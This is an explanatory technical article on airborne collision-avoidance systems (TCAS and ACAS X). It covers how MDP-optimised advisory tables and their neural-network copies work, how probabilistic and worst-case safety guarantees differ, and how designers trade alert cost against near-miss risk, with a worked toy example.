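# Probabilistic and worst-case safety guarantees for learned aircraft collision avoidance

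## What a collision-avoidance policy does and two ways to call it safe

An airborne collision-avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot how to manoeuvre when a collision looks imminent. It is the last of several layers of protection. Flight planning keeps most aircraft apart (for instance, eastbound traffic flies at odd altitudes and westbound traffic at even ones), and air traffic controllers and pilots watching for other traffic prevent most of the remaining conflicts. Collision avoidance covers roughly the final minute before an impact, after the other layers have failed. Since the 1990s, large airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its successors, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) family, use a table of numbers that a computer optimised, and researchers have compressed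 early versions of that table into neural networks.

Nobody can test such a system in every possible encounter, so a claim that it is safe has to rest on an argument. Two kinds are in use. One puts an upper limit on the probability of a dangerous approach. The other aims to show that a dangerous approach cannot happen as long as the aircraft keep within stated limits of motion. The second is not simply a stronger version of the first.

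### The encounter

The ownship is the aircraft that carries the system, and the intruder is the aircraft it must avoid. Once a second, the system uses its current estimate of both aircraft's positions and motion to issue an advisory, such as "descend at 1,500 ft/min or more", "do not climb", or "clear of conflict" (COC), which means no alert. A policy is a rule that assigns an advisory to every state an encounter can be in. Because the pilot may respond late and the intruder may level off or turn, the system applies the policy again each second, and a later advisory can strengthen, weaken or reverse an earlier one.

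A collision-avoidance system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions (NMACs). An NMAC occurs when two aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically at the same moment. An aircraft that passes 150 ft directly above another has not had an NMAC. A system can therefore prevent one by keeping the aircraft far enough apart either vertically, by climbing or descending, or horizontally, by turning.

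The NMAC serves as a proxy for a collision, partly for convenience. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) points out that a simulator that counts NMACs can treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape. It cites an estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs is an actual collision. The NMAC cylinder is sized for crewed aircraft, and researchers have proposed smaller ones for small drones. Any estimate of NMAC risk therefore depends on the cylinder size chosen.

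### TCAS and the trouble with rules

Two collisions in California, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986, led the United States to require an independent collision-avoidance system on large aircraft. International rules now require one on aircraft that have more than 19 seats or weigh more than 5,700 kg. TCAS advisories are purely vertical, because airliners manoeuvre better vertically than horizontally and a climb or descent keeps the aircraft on its route.

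Setting aside its many special cases, TCAS first projects both aircraft forward in straight lines at their current velocities, and alerts if the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance fall below certain thresholds. It then chooses a direction, called the sense of the advisory, by projecting a standard climb and a standard descent and taking whichever leaves the larger vertical gap at closest approach. Both projections assume a five-second pilot delay followed by a constant vertical acceleration. Finally, it sets the strength by picking the weakest advisory in that direction that still achieves a required gap. Katz and colleagues give an example in which the required gap is 400 ft and the chosen direction is down. Limiting the climb to 500 ft/min or stopping it altogether would leave too small a gap, but descending at 1,500 ft/min would leave enough, so the pilot gets that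 advisory rather than the harsher one to descend at 2,500 ft/min.

According to modelling studies cited by Katz and colleagues, TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft carries it, and by a factor of about 62 when both carry it and both pilots comply.

Projecting each aircraft along a single straight path ignores uncertainty about what either will do next. Near a busy airport, two pilots who can see each other and are about to turn away may briefly be on converging paths, and their projected paths look the same as those of two aircraft about to collide. As traffic grew denser, TCAS produced more of these nuisance alerts, and pilots who have sat through many of them may come to distrust the one they need. TCAS can also fail to prevent a collision when someone behaves in a way that its logic does not assume. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002,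 the crew of one aircraft followed a controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory, and the two aircraft collided. Katz and colleagues count the deterministic TCAS logic among the factors in that accident.

Adjusting the thresholds in TCAS is difficult because its many if-then rules interact. A change to one rule can shift both the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict, so even a small revision needs extensive analysis before regulators will approve it.

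### ACAS X

The designers of ACAS X replaced rules about what to advise with a probability model of how the aircraft may move and a list of penalties. The penalty is large for an NMAC and small for alerting, strengthening an advisory, or reversing one. A computer then solves a Markov decision process to find the advisory with the lowest expected total penalty in each state. The resulting numbers are stored in the logic table, and in flight the equipment looks them up and issues the best-scoring advisory. To revise the system, the designers change the model or the penalties and recompute the table, and the manufacturer replaces the old table with the new one.

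When both aircraft are level, at nearly the same altitude and still some way apart, the optimised policy tends to delay its alert, because the intruder may still drift above or below and an early alert could send the ownship the wrong way. Nobody had to specify this behaviour. Someone writing rules by hand could have thought of it, but would then have had to decide how long to wait in each of a great many situations, all of which the optimisation settles at once.

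ACAS X comes in several variants. ACAS Xa, the direct successor to TCAS for large aircraft, gives the same vertical advisories. Its European performance standard, EUROCAE's *ED-256A* (2023), and its American one, DO-385A, both came out in June 2023. They also cover Xo, a mode for special operations such as approaches to closely spaced runways. ICAO, the UN civil aviation agency, has accepted Xa as another way to meet the requirement that TCAS meets. ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft. Many of these cannot climb as hard as an airliner, so Xu adds turn advisories to a gentler set of vertical ones. RTCA (2024), the American standards body, published the Xu standard, DO-386, in December 2020. ACAS sXu does a similar job for small drones, and its standard, DO-396, followed in December 2022.

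ACAS Xr, for helicopters and other aircraft that take off vertically, has taken longest. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026) invited comments on a draft until 4 May 2026, and in June the FAA (2026), the American regulator, still listed the Xr standard as in work. Airworthiness guidance comes after the published standard, and in the same list the FAA expects to issue it for Xa in April 2027 and for Xu in June 2028.

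The delay over Xr has drawn public attention since January 2025, when a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac in Washington. It was the first collision of a jet transport anywhere in nine years. According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS performed as intended, which indicates how much its design leaves uncovered. The NTSB (2026), which investigates American air accidents, has since urged the FAA to require the appropriate ACAS X variant on new and existing aircraft that must carry TCAS. It also wants Xr on every rotorcraft in Class B airspace, the controlled airspace around the busiest airports, once the standard is published.

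### Learned copies

The standardised systems all use tables, and neural networks are used only in research. Researchers first tried them because the tables are large and the computers that regulators certify for aircraft have little memory. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers. Here, it takes the encounter state as input and outputs a score for each advisory. Training adjusts the numbers until the scores are close to those in the table.

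In this setting, "learned" means only that the network is trained to reproduce the table's entries. It is not trained on recordings of flights, and it does not improve by trial and error. The network can therefore be wrong in two independent ways. The table may rest on a poor model of how aircraft behave, in which case even a perfect copy inherits the fault, or the network may copy the table inexactly. A good imitation score is evidence only about how accurately the network copies the table.

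In some of the earliest work on verifying neural networks, researchers checked single outputs of prototypes trained on an early version of the Xu table. They checked, for example, that the network advises a strong right turn when the intruder approaches from the left. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, regard such results as sanity checks that do not guarantee the aircraft stay apart over time, and set out to prove that the aircraft do stay apart as well. Parts of ACAS X were still in development and not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two imitations, which they describe as "notional examples" inspired by early versions of Xa and Xu, and released the code.

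VerticalCAS, the imitation of Xa, describes an encounter by five quantities: the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and tau (τ), the number of seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Tau alone represents the horizontal geometry, which the system cannot influence. HorizontalCAS, the imitation of Xu, instead uses the range, the bearing, the relative heading, the speed of each aircraft and the previous advisory, and its tau counts down to the loss of vertical separation. Julian and Kochenderfer fixed the speeds at 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder.

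| System | Advisory | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | COC | Clear of conflict, no alert |
| | DNC, DND | Do not climb, do not descend |
| | DES1500, CL1500 | Descend or climb at 1,500 ft/min or more |
| | SDES1500, SCL1500 | Strengthen the descent or climb to 1,500 ft/min or more |
| | SDES2500, SCL2500 | Strengthen the descent or climb to 2,500 ft/min or more |
| HorizontalCAS | COC | Clear of conflict; turn either way at up to 1.5°/s |
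| | WL, WR | Weak turn left or right, 1 to 2°/s |
| | SL, SR | Strong turn left or right, 2 to 4°/s |

Both imitations are much simpler than the systems that inspired them. They consider only one intruder, and they lack the messages that two aircraft with ACAS X exchange so that they don't both choose to climb. A proof about VerticalCAS is therefore not a proof about ACAS Xa. The method may carry over, and Julian and Kochenderfer claim no more than that.

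### Two guarantees

Suppose, then, that an engineer declares one of these networks safe. Write π for the policy that the network implements. The declaration could mean this:

P(NMAC | π, T) ≤ p

In words, the probability of an NMAC is at most p under the transition model T, where T gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and advisory. This is a probabilistic guarantee. Or the declaration could mean this:

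for every behaviour d in D: no NMAC occurs under π

Here D is a bounded set of behaviours, for example every sequence in which each aircraft's acceleration stays between a stated minimum and maximum. This is a worst-case guarantee. Either statement also needs a set of starting states, such as all encounters in which the intruder is just entering sensor range.

Probabilistic and worst-case guarantees treat unlikely events very differently. In the model behind VerticalCAS, the intruder's vertical acceleration each second is zero with probability one half, and one eighth of gravity upward or downward with probability one quarter each. An intruder in level flight that draws the upward value ten times in a row will rise about 200 ft, enough to spoil many avoidance manoeuvres. The chance of such a run is one quarter to the tenth power, or about one in a million. If the run ends in an NMAC, it adds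 about a millionth to the probability of an NMAC in that encounter, so a probabilistic guarantee may well still hold, but a worst-case guarantee whose D allows those accelerations cannot. Julian and Kochenderfer establish worst-case guarantees by reachability analysis, which checks whether an NMAC is possible, however small its probability.

For that reason they expected the proof to need tighter limits on motion than the model used to produce the table. Some limit is unavoidable, because an unrestricted intruder at least as fast and agile as the ownship could chase it down. The worst-case guarantee would be stronger than the probabilistic one if D contained everything that T considers possible, because p would then be zero. If D leaves out any of those possibilities, neither guarantee implies the other.

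A probabilistic guarantee does not show which encounters contribute to p. The risk may be spread thinly over all of them, or it may be concentrated in one rare geometry where the policy fails every time, which would matter to an operator whose routes produce that geometry daily. The guarantee also holds only if real aircraft behave as T describes, and T models pilots crudely, with three possible accelerations each second. A worst-case guarantee does not depend on T being right, but it does not cover anything outside D, including a pilot who responds slightly more slowly than the bounds permit. It also does not estimate how often real flights fall outside D.

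Neither guarantee limits how often a policy alerts. A policy that ordered a manoeuvre whenever another aircraft came within range might satisfy both and still be useless, because it would give too many unnecessary alerts, as TCAS did near busy airports.

The usual ways of building and testing these systems provide neither guarantee. Simulation only estimates the probability of an NMAC. Katz and colleagues note that measuring a probability of one in a billion takes billions of simulated encounters, and a run without an NMAC does not prove that none is possible. Optimisation yields the policy with the lowest expected cost under T. An NMAC has a very high cost but is not forbidden, so the policy will accept some risk of one wherever avoiding it would add too much alert cost.

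## Computing the policy by minimising expected cost

The policy allows that risk because of how a computer fills in the logic table. The computation models the encounter as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the states an encounter can be in, the actions available, the probability that each state and action lead to each possible next state, and a cost for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. VerticalCAS, the imitation of ACAS Xa, is simple enough to go through part by part.

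### The VerticalCAS model

A computer cannot store a value for every possible altitude and speed, so Julian and Kochenderfer restrict each state variable to a grid of values.

| State variable | Range | Grid values |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, h | −8,000 to 8,000 ft | 65 |
| Ownship's vertical rate | −6,000 to 6,000 ft/min | 39 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −6,000 to 6,000 ft/min | 39 |
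| τ | 0 to 40 s | 41 |
| Previous advisory | the nine advisories | 9 |

Together these make a little over 36.4 million states. The state has to include the previous advisory because the model adds a penalty when a new advisory reverses it.

Each extra variable multiplies the number of states, so τ alone represents the whole horizontal situation. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011), part of the early work towards ACAS X, needed about 730,000 states to describe range, relative speed and direction. Replacing the 41 values of τ in VerticalCAS with those states would bring its total to about 650 billion.

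The actions are the nine advisories, and each limits how the ownship accelerates vertically.

| Advisory | Ownship's vertical acceleration (ft/s²) |
|---|---|
| COC | −10.7 to 10.7 |
| DNC | −16.1 to −8.33 |
| DND | 8.33 to 16.1 |
| DES1500 | −16.2 to −8.33 |
| CL1500 | 8.33 to 16.2 |
| SDES1500, SDES2500 | −16.2 to −10.7 |
| SCL1500, SCL2500 | 10.7 to 16.2 |

A pilot who obeys an advisory accelerates at between about a quarter and a half of g, the acceleration due to gravity (32.2 ft/s²), until the aircraft reaches the ordered vertical rate. An aircraft that already complies keeps its rate.

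The model reduces each of these ranges to three values, as it does the intruder's range of ±g/8 (about 4 ft/s²): the mean has probability 0.5 and each extreme 0.25. Three values for each aircraft make nine combinations, so each state and advisory lead to at most nine outcomes one second later. The relative altitude changes as follows:

new h = h + (intruder's rate + ½ × intruder's acceleration) − (ownship's rate + ½ × ownship's acceleration)

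Suppose both aircraft are level, the intruder is 200 ft above, and the pilot is following DES1500. In the middle case, the ownship accelerates downward at 12.3 ft/s² and the intruder stays level. After one second, the gap is 206 ft and the ownship is descending at about half of the ordered 25 ft/s (1,500 ft/min). The best combination of accelerations gives a gap of 210 ft and the worst 202 ft, each with probability 1/16. The gap hardly widens in the first second, but the ownship's new vertical speed will widen it in the seconds that follow.

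The last part of the model is the cost. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010), which proposed this approach for replacing the TCAS rules, defined the cost of each encounter as C + λA, where C is 1 if an NMAC occurs and 0 otherwise, A is 1 if the system alerts and 0 otherwise, and λ is the alert cost. VerticalCAS also penalises reversing, strengthening or weakening an advisory, and sending the ownship through the intruder's altitude.

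*Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) describes an ACAS X prototype that assigned a cost of 1 to an NMAC, 0.0025 to an alert, 0.008 to a reversal and 0.009 to a strengthening. It prohibited certain changes of advisory by giving them a cost of 1, the same as an NMAC. The cost function also included a reward of one billionth for each second without an advisory, just enough to make the prototype drop an advisory once the threat had passed.

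### Working backwards

Write Q(s, a) for the expected total cost of issuing advisory a in state s and then choosing the best advisory in every later second. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

C(s, a) is the immediate cost. The sum runs over every next state s′, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, and the minimum is over the advisories a′ available there. Q(s, a) is therefore the immediate cost of an advisory plus the average future cost, assuming the best advisory is chosen at every later step. The policy issues the advisory with the lowest Q. Julian and Kochenderfer use rewards, which are negative costs, so they maximise instead. They also multiply the sum by a discount factor so that the calculation converges.

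Q appears on both sides of the equation, but τ mostly removes the circularity. A state with τ = 10 leads only to states with τ = 9, so the computer can calculate the costs for τ = 10 once it has those for τ = 9. The general procedure, value iteration, starts with every Q at zero and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation to every state and advisory until the values stop changing. Julian and Kochenderfer solve VerticalCAS in a few minutes with a variant called Gauss-Seidel, which uses each new value as soon as it is calculated.

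The calculation is fast because the computer works out the expected cost of continuing from each state only once, however many paths lead through it, instead of following individual encounters. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), the ACAS X model of the time had more possible trajectories than there are particles in the universe, yet an ordinary desktop computer optimised the table in about ten minutes.

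The grid makes the answer approximate because the next state may fall between grid points, as the 206 ft gap after one second might in the example above. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) uses interpolation for such states in an earlier version of VerticalCAS, taking a weighted average of the values at the surrounding grid points. This is one reason to store the Q values and not just the best advisory for each state, since advisories such as "climb" and "descend" can't be averaged.

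### A toy example

The whole calculation can be shown on a much smaller problem, which resembles *Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, a practice problem for readers of the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making*, but has fewer variables. The relative altitude h is a whole number of levels. An NMAC, which costs 1, occurs if h = 0 when the time runs out. Each second the system either stays silent, which costs nothing, or alerts, which costs 0.05 and moves the ownship one level away from the intruder. In the same second, the intruder drifts by −1, 0 or +1 level with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

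With one second left and h = 0, the intruder stays at its level with probability 0.5, so the expected cost without an alert is 0.50. If the system alerts, the ownship moves one level away, and an NMAC occurs only if the intruder drifts the same way, with probability 0.25. The expected cost is then 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30, so alerting is better. At h = ±1, the expected cost is 0.25 without an alert and 0.05 with one, because the alert moves the ownship out of the intruder's reach. At h = ±2 there is no danger, and the expected cost without an alert is 0.

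With two seconds left, the best costs just found take the place of the final ones. An alert at h = 0 leads to h = 0 with probability 0.25, to one level of separation with probability 0.5, and to two levels with probability 0.25. Its expected cost is therefore

0.05 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.15

Silence costs 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175, so the policy alerts. The other entries come out the same way.

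| Seconds left | h | Cost of silence | Cost of an alert | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | alert |
| 1 | ±1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | alert |
| 1 | ±2 | 0 | 0.05 | silence |
| 2 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.15 | alert |
| 2 | ±1 | 0.10 | 0.0625 | alert |
| 2 | ±2 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | silence |

Starting from h = 0 with two seconds left, the best policy still results in an NMAC if the intruder follows the ownship twice in a row, which has probability 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%. No policy can do better, because the ownship can move at most one level a second.

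With three seconds left, the policy starts to accept avoidable risk. At h = 0, alerting now has an expected cost of 0.122 and waiting has one of 0.106, so the policy waits. Waiting gives a 3.1% chance of an NMAC, compared with 1.6% for alerting at once, but it reduces the average number of alerts over the encounter from 2.125 to 1.5. At 0.05 per alert, this saves 0.031, about twice the cost of the added risk.

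At h = ±1 with three seconds left, staying silent and alerting have exactly the same expected cost, 0.071875. If the system alerts and then follows the best policy, the intruder can never get back to the ownship's level, so an NMAC is impossible. If it stays silent, the chance of an NMAC is 1.6%. Only alerting therefore meets a worst-case guarantee against an NMAC. The expected costs are equal because the calculation puts NMAC risk and alerts on the same scale, where the lower risk from alerting is exactly offset by the added cost of alerts.

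The policy is therefore optimal only on average, given the model and the specified costs. Its designers chose to use averages deliberately. Kochenderfer and colleagues argued in 2010 that a system that alerts whenever any possible trajectory leads to a conflict will usually alert too often, because it treats improbable threats like probable ones.

### Two places where the best policy stays silent

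Waiting at h = 0 in the toy example corresponds to the delayed alert that ACAS X gives when both aircraft are level and nearly at the same altitude. On a plot of the best advisory against altitude and time, the delay appears as a notch at the early edge of the alerting region. In the toy example, waiting helps only because the intruder may drift away on its own, whereas in a real system it may also avoid a later reversal. According to the 2012 article by Kochenderfer and colleagues, the notch surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS has no such delay.

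The policy also issues no alert at the opposite edge of the region, where only a few seconds remain and the aircraft are close in altitude, because pilots could not respond in time. Suppose that pilots in the toy example needed one second to respond. With one second left at h = 0, an alert would not change the outcome, but it would raise the expected cost from 0.50 to 0.55, so the policy would not issue one. In the 2010 model, every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, and the policy likewise issues no alert when less time than that remains.

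The name "clear of conflict" is misleading in that situation, since the aircraft may be about to collide. In the earlier VerticalCAS, Julian and colleagues dealt with this by reusing the advisory for τ = 6 whenever τ fell below 6 seconds. That is a sensible precaution, because a real pilot might respond faster than modelled, but it means the system no longer follows the computed optimum in those last seconds. Anyone checking such a policy should expect it to give no alert in some of the most dangerous states, and should ask whether an alert could have helped before treating this as a fault.

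### Slow pilots

The late notch depends on the assumption that every pilot takes exactly the same time to respond. If there is some chance that the pilot responds at once, an alert with two seconds left is worth trying, and the notch shrinks or disappears. The MDP can include this chance if the state records whether the pilot has started to respond.

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer built models in which the pilot responds after a random delay. After a first advisory, the pilot has a 1/6 probability of starting to respond in each second, so the delay averages five seconds but varies widely. About 16% of the time, the pilot has still not started after ten such chances. For later advisories, the probability is 1/4 per second and the average delay is three seconds. In the simpler version of the model, a pilot who receives a changed advisory either follows it or stops following any advisory.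 In the fuller version, a pilot who has not yet responded to the change keeps following the old advisory. Reversals therefore take effect more slowly, so the policy issues them in a wider range of states. The fuller version also increases the number of states in the vertical part of the problem from 472,000 to 1.75 million.

They then tested each policy on half a million simulated encounters, including some with pilots the policy had not been designed for. The table below covers the policy that assumes fixed delays, the policy that uses the simpler probabilistic model, and TCAS.

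| Logic | NMACs per 100,000 encounters, fixed delays | NMACs per 100,000 encounters, variable delays | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for fixed delays | 5.8 | 14.0 | 11.5% |
| Optimised for variable delays | 5.9 | 7.2 | 12.9% |
| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 | 47.5% |

The standard error averaged about 10% of each estimate, so the difference between 5.8 and 5.9 is not meaningful, but the difference between 14.0 and 7.2 is. The policy built for punctual pilots has more than double the NMAC rate when pilots are not punctual. The policy that allows for variable delays issues a few more alerts and is almost as safe when pilots are punctual. Both optimised policies beat TCAS in this comparison, but which policy is "optimal" depends heavily on the transition model. A modest change in how pilots behave undid much of the benefit of optimising.

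### Uncertain positions

So far the system has known exactly which state it is in. In flight it has only noisy measurements (some transponders, for example, report altitude in steps of 100 ft), so ACAS X works with a belief, which is a set of possible states with a probability for each. To choose an advisory, it looks up the cost of each advisory in every state that it considers possible and averages them using those probabilities:

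expected cost of a = Σ b(s) × Q(s, a)

where b(s) is the probability that the true state is s. The system then issues the advisory with the lowest average. This method is called QMDP, and Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer credit it to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*.

In the toy example, averaging the costs can lead to a different action from averaging the positions. Suppose one second is left and the intruder is equally likely to be one level above or one level below. Its average position is h = 0, where the best action in the table is an alert. QMDP instead averages the cost of each action over the two possible positions. A climb costs 0.05 if the intruder is below. If the intruder is above, the climb brings the ownship to its level and costs 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. The average is 0.30, and a descent has the same average.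 Silence costs 0.25 in either case, so QMDP stays silent, although an alert would be the right choice if the intruder's side were known.

QMDP is an approximation because its Q values are calculated as if the system will know the state exactly from the next second onwards. It therefore assigns no value to an action whose only benefit is better information. In the 2010 report, Kochenderfer and colleagues considered this acceptable for collision avoidance because a climb or descent has a negligible effect on how well the sensors locate the intruder. Computing a policy over all possible beliefs would avoid the approximation but is far harder.

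The belief also covers things that no sensor reports directly. The system infers whether the pilot is responding from changes in the ownship's vertical rate. The optimisation assumes that τ is known and falls by exactly one each second, but either aircraft may turn and change it. In flight, ACAS X therefore works out a probability for each possible value of τ and averages the costs over those values as well.

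In one encounter described by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, the expected costs at the moment of the first alert were close, at 0.044 for a descent, 0.046 for no alert and 0.055 for a climb. The system ordered a descent, strengthened it two seconds later, and the aircraft were 441 ft apart vertically at their closest horizontal approach. TCAS ordered the same descent six seconds later, and an NMAC followed. This is a single encounter, and the optimised system does not always alert earlier. The 2013 report by Asmar and Kochenderfer shows that ACAS X tends to alert about five seconds later than TCAS when the aircraft are level and head-on.

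Before ACAS X selects the advisory with the lowest expected cost, it adds online costs, which are penalties for factors that the table leaves out. Some depend on the ownship's height above the ground, and others on the time since the last advisory changed. Including these factors in the MDP would require more state variables. In the 2013 prototype, reversing an advisory within ten seconds of issuing it added 0.05 to the cost, as much as a five-percentage-point increase in the probability of an NMAC. Descend advisories had an infinite cost near the ground, so the system would not issue one there, whatever the risk from the intruder. Because the optimisation leaves out these penalties, its expected costs may assume a later reversal that the penalties would discourage. Any guarantee about the system therefore has to cover the policy with the online costs included.

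## Setting the cost of an alert against the risk of a near miss

The cost function penalizes alerts because most are unnecessary, and unnecessary alerts do harm. The FAA has recorded more than 100,000 encounters with TCAS alerts in 21 busy areas around American airports. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that more than 80% of the TCAS alerts in these data came during normal operations. In about half of all cases, one aircraft was flying under visual flight rules and passing another at the usual vertical distance of 500 ft. A further 12% came on approaches to parallel runways.

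Pilots must follow an advisory even when it contradicts a controller, so a needless climb takes the aircraft off its assigned altitude and may carry it towards a third aircraft. It also adds work for the pilots and the controller. Repeated nuisance alerts reduce pilots' trust. According to the 2012 article by Kochenderfer and colleagues, some operators switch off TCAS advisories for approaches to parallel runways because they are so frequent. Those aircraft then get no advisory if a neighbouring aircraft strays into their path, so too many alerts can raise the risk of a collision.

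### When an alert is worth giving

Suppose the system has a single chance to alert. Let p₀ be the probability of an NMAC if it stays silent, p₁ the probability if it alerts, N the cost of an NMAC and c the alert cost. Silence has an expected cost of p₀N, and alerting has one of c + p₁N. Alerting is therefore cheaper when

(p₀ − p₁) × N > c

An alert is worth giving when the reduction in NMAC probability, multiplied by the cost of an NMAC, exceeds the cost of the alert. The 2013 ACAS X prototype set these costs at 1 for an NMAC and 0.0025 for an alert, so an alert has to lower the probability of an NMAC by more than 0.25 percentage points, equivalent to preventing one NMAC for every 400 alerts.

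The decision depends on how much an alert would reduce the probability of an NMAC, whatever that probability is without the alert. If an NMAC is 90% likely with or without an alert, the rule gives no alert, which is why the policy issues no alerts in the last few seconds. If an alert would cut the probability from 1% to zero, the prototype's costs easily justify it. Only the ratio of c to N affects the decision, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

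In a real encounter, the system decides again every second, and an alert now may prevent a later alert or make another necessary, so the comparison has to cover the rest of the encounter. Alerting now is better when the reduction in NMAC probability, multiplied by N, exceeds c times the average number of extra alerts. Penalties for reversing or strengthening an advisory are included in the same way.

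### The toy example at a higher alert cost

In the toy example, one alert can lower the probability of an NMAC by at most 0.25. With one second left, it lowers it from 0.50 to 0.25 at h = 0, and from 0.25 to zero at h = ±1. Raising the alert cost from 0.05 to 0.30 therefore produces a policy that never alerts. With two seconds left at h = 0, the intruder has an even chance of still being level with the ownship a second later, and otherwise it is one level away. The probability of an NMAC is then

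0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375

The other states with two seconds left work out in the same way.

| h | NMAC probability, alert cost 0.05 | Average alerts, alert cost 0.05 | NMAC probability, alert cost 0.30 | Average alerts, alert cost 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | 1.75 | 0.375 | 0 |
| ±1 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| ±2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 |

Both policies are optimal for their alert costs, and the aircraft dynamics are the same in both. At h = ±1, the policy with the lower alert cost makes an NMAC impossible, while the one with the higher cost leaves a one-in-four chance. The designer's choice of alert cost alone therefore determines whether a worst-case guarantee holds from that state.

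Trying every alert cost between these two gives a small trade-off curve. Only three outcomes are possible from h = 0 with two seconds left.

| Alert cost | What the policy does | Average alerts | NMAC probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.083 | Alerts at once, and again unless two levels clear | 1.75 | 0.0625 |
| 0.083 to 0.25 | Waits a second, then alerts | 1 | 0.125 |
| Above 0.25 | Never alerts | 0 | 0.375 |

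The first alert on this curve lowers the NMAC probability by 0.25. The next 0.75 of an alert lowers it by only 0.0625, or 0.083 per alert. The policy changes at alert costs equal to these two rates, so the alert cost is the smallest reduction in risk per alert that the designer will accept. Lowering the alert cost to help a safety proof succeed will cause more nuisance alerts, and there may still be states, such as h = 0 here, from which no policy is safe.

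### What designers measure

Nobody can work out such a curve by hand for a real system, so designers simulate encounters and count the alerts and NMACs. Their main safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. A risk ratio of 0.05 means that NMACs with the system, including any it causes, are one-twentieth as frequent as they would be without it.

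The main measure on the other side is how often the system alerts in encounters that were never dangerous. Designers also count the following:

- disruptive alerts, which order a climb or descent that the pilot was not already making;
- reversals, in which an advisory changes direction, for example from "descend" to "climb";
- altitude crossings, in which the advisory takes the ownship through the intruder's altitude;
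- strengthenings, in which the system orders a faster climb or descent than before.

Reversals and crossings matter because pilots find them alarming. A pilot who sees an intruder below may well think an order to descend is a mistake.

Holland and colleagues describe an encounter that shows the difference. The ownship was descending and the intruder was climbing, and both were about to level off at altitudes 500 ft apart. In simulation, TCAS issued an instruction to descend through the intruder's altitude, reversed it to a climb, and then issued an instruction to level off. ACAS X alerted slightly later and issued only one instruction, to level off, which the pilot already intended to do.

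The risk ratio and the alert rate come from different sets of encounters. Recorded flights contain too few NMACs to measure risk, so Holland and colleagues generated millions of encounters from a model fitted to nine months of American radar data. To measure alert rates, they mostly replayed the FAA's recordings. Dividing one result by the other therefore does not give the number of alerts issued for each NMAC prevented. The recordings are also biased because they include only encounters in which TCAS alerted. They can show where TCAS alerts and ACAS X does not, but not where only ACAS X would alert. Earlier tests by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer are somewhat reassuring, because they used encounters from a model and still found far fewer alerts than with TCAS.

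### Fifteen months of tuning

The optimisation finds the best policy for a given set of costs, which the designers must choose. Holland and colleagues spent fifteen months adjusting the costs over nine rounds. In each round they computed a table, simulated it alongside TCAS, ranked its problems, and changed the costs that seemed responsible. Sometimes they had to add a cost because no existing one addressed the problem.

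The first table was much safer than TCAS but unsuitable for pilots. It produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS and 54% more altitude crossings. In one simulated encounter, it reversed its advisory ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The team raised the cost of a first reversal and made the cost of any further reversal infinite. They judged a reversal acceptable only if the intruder had manoeuvred after the first alert and created a new danger, because otherwise the system should have chosen a better advisory to begin with.

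The first three tables also alerted less often than TCAS overall but issued more climb and descend advisories. Raising the general alert cost helped, as did adding a cost that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical rates. The added cost penalized "level off" less than "climb" for an aircraft already descending, and in later rounds milder advisories replaced many of the disruptive ones.

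Every such change requires a new table and new simulations, which take a lot of computation. Katz and colleagues describe surrogate models as a way to reduce this work. A surrogate model is a quick statistical approximation, fitted to a limited number of full simulations, that predicts how a new set of costs will perform. Designers then need to run the full simulation only for the most promising sets.

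### ACAS X compared with TCAS

Two papers from the team give results from different stages of this work.

| Measure | Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2012 | Holland and colleagues, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio, TCAS | 0.0896 | 0.0360 |
| Risk ratio, ACAS X | 0.0480 | 0.0148 |
| Change in NMAC risk | −47% | −59% |
| Change in all alerts | −40% | −59% |
| Change in alerts when passing 500 ft apart | −56% | −67% |
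| Change in disruptive alerts | not given | −28% |
| Change in reversals | not given | −65% |
| Change in altitude crossings | not given | −53% |
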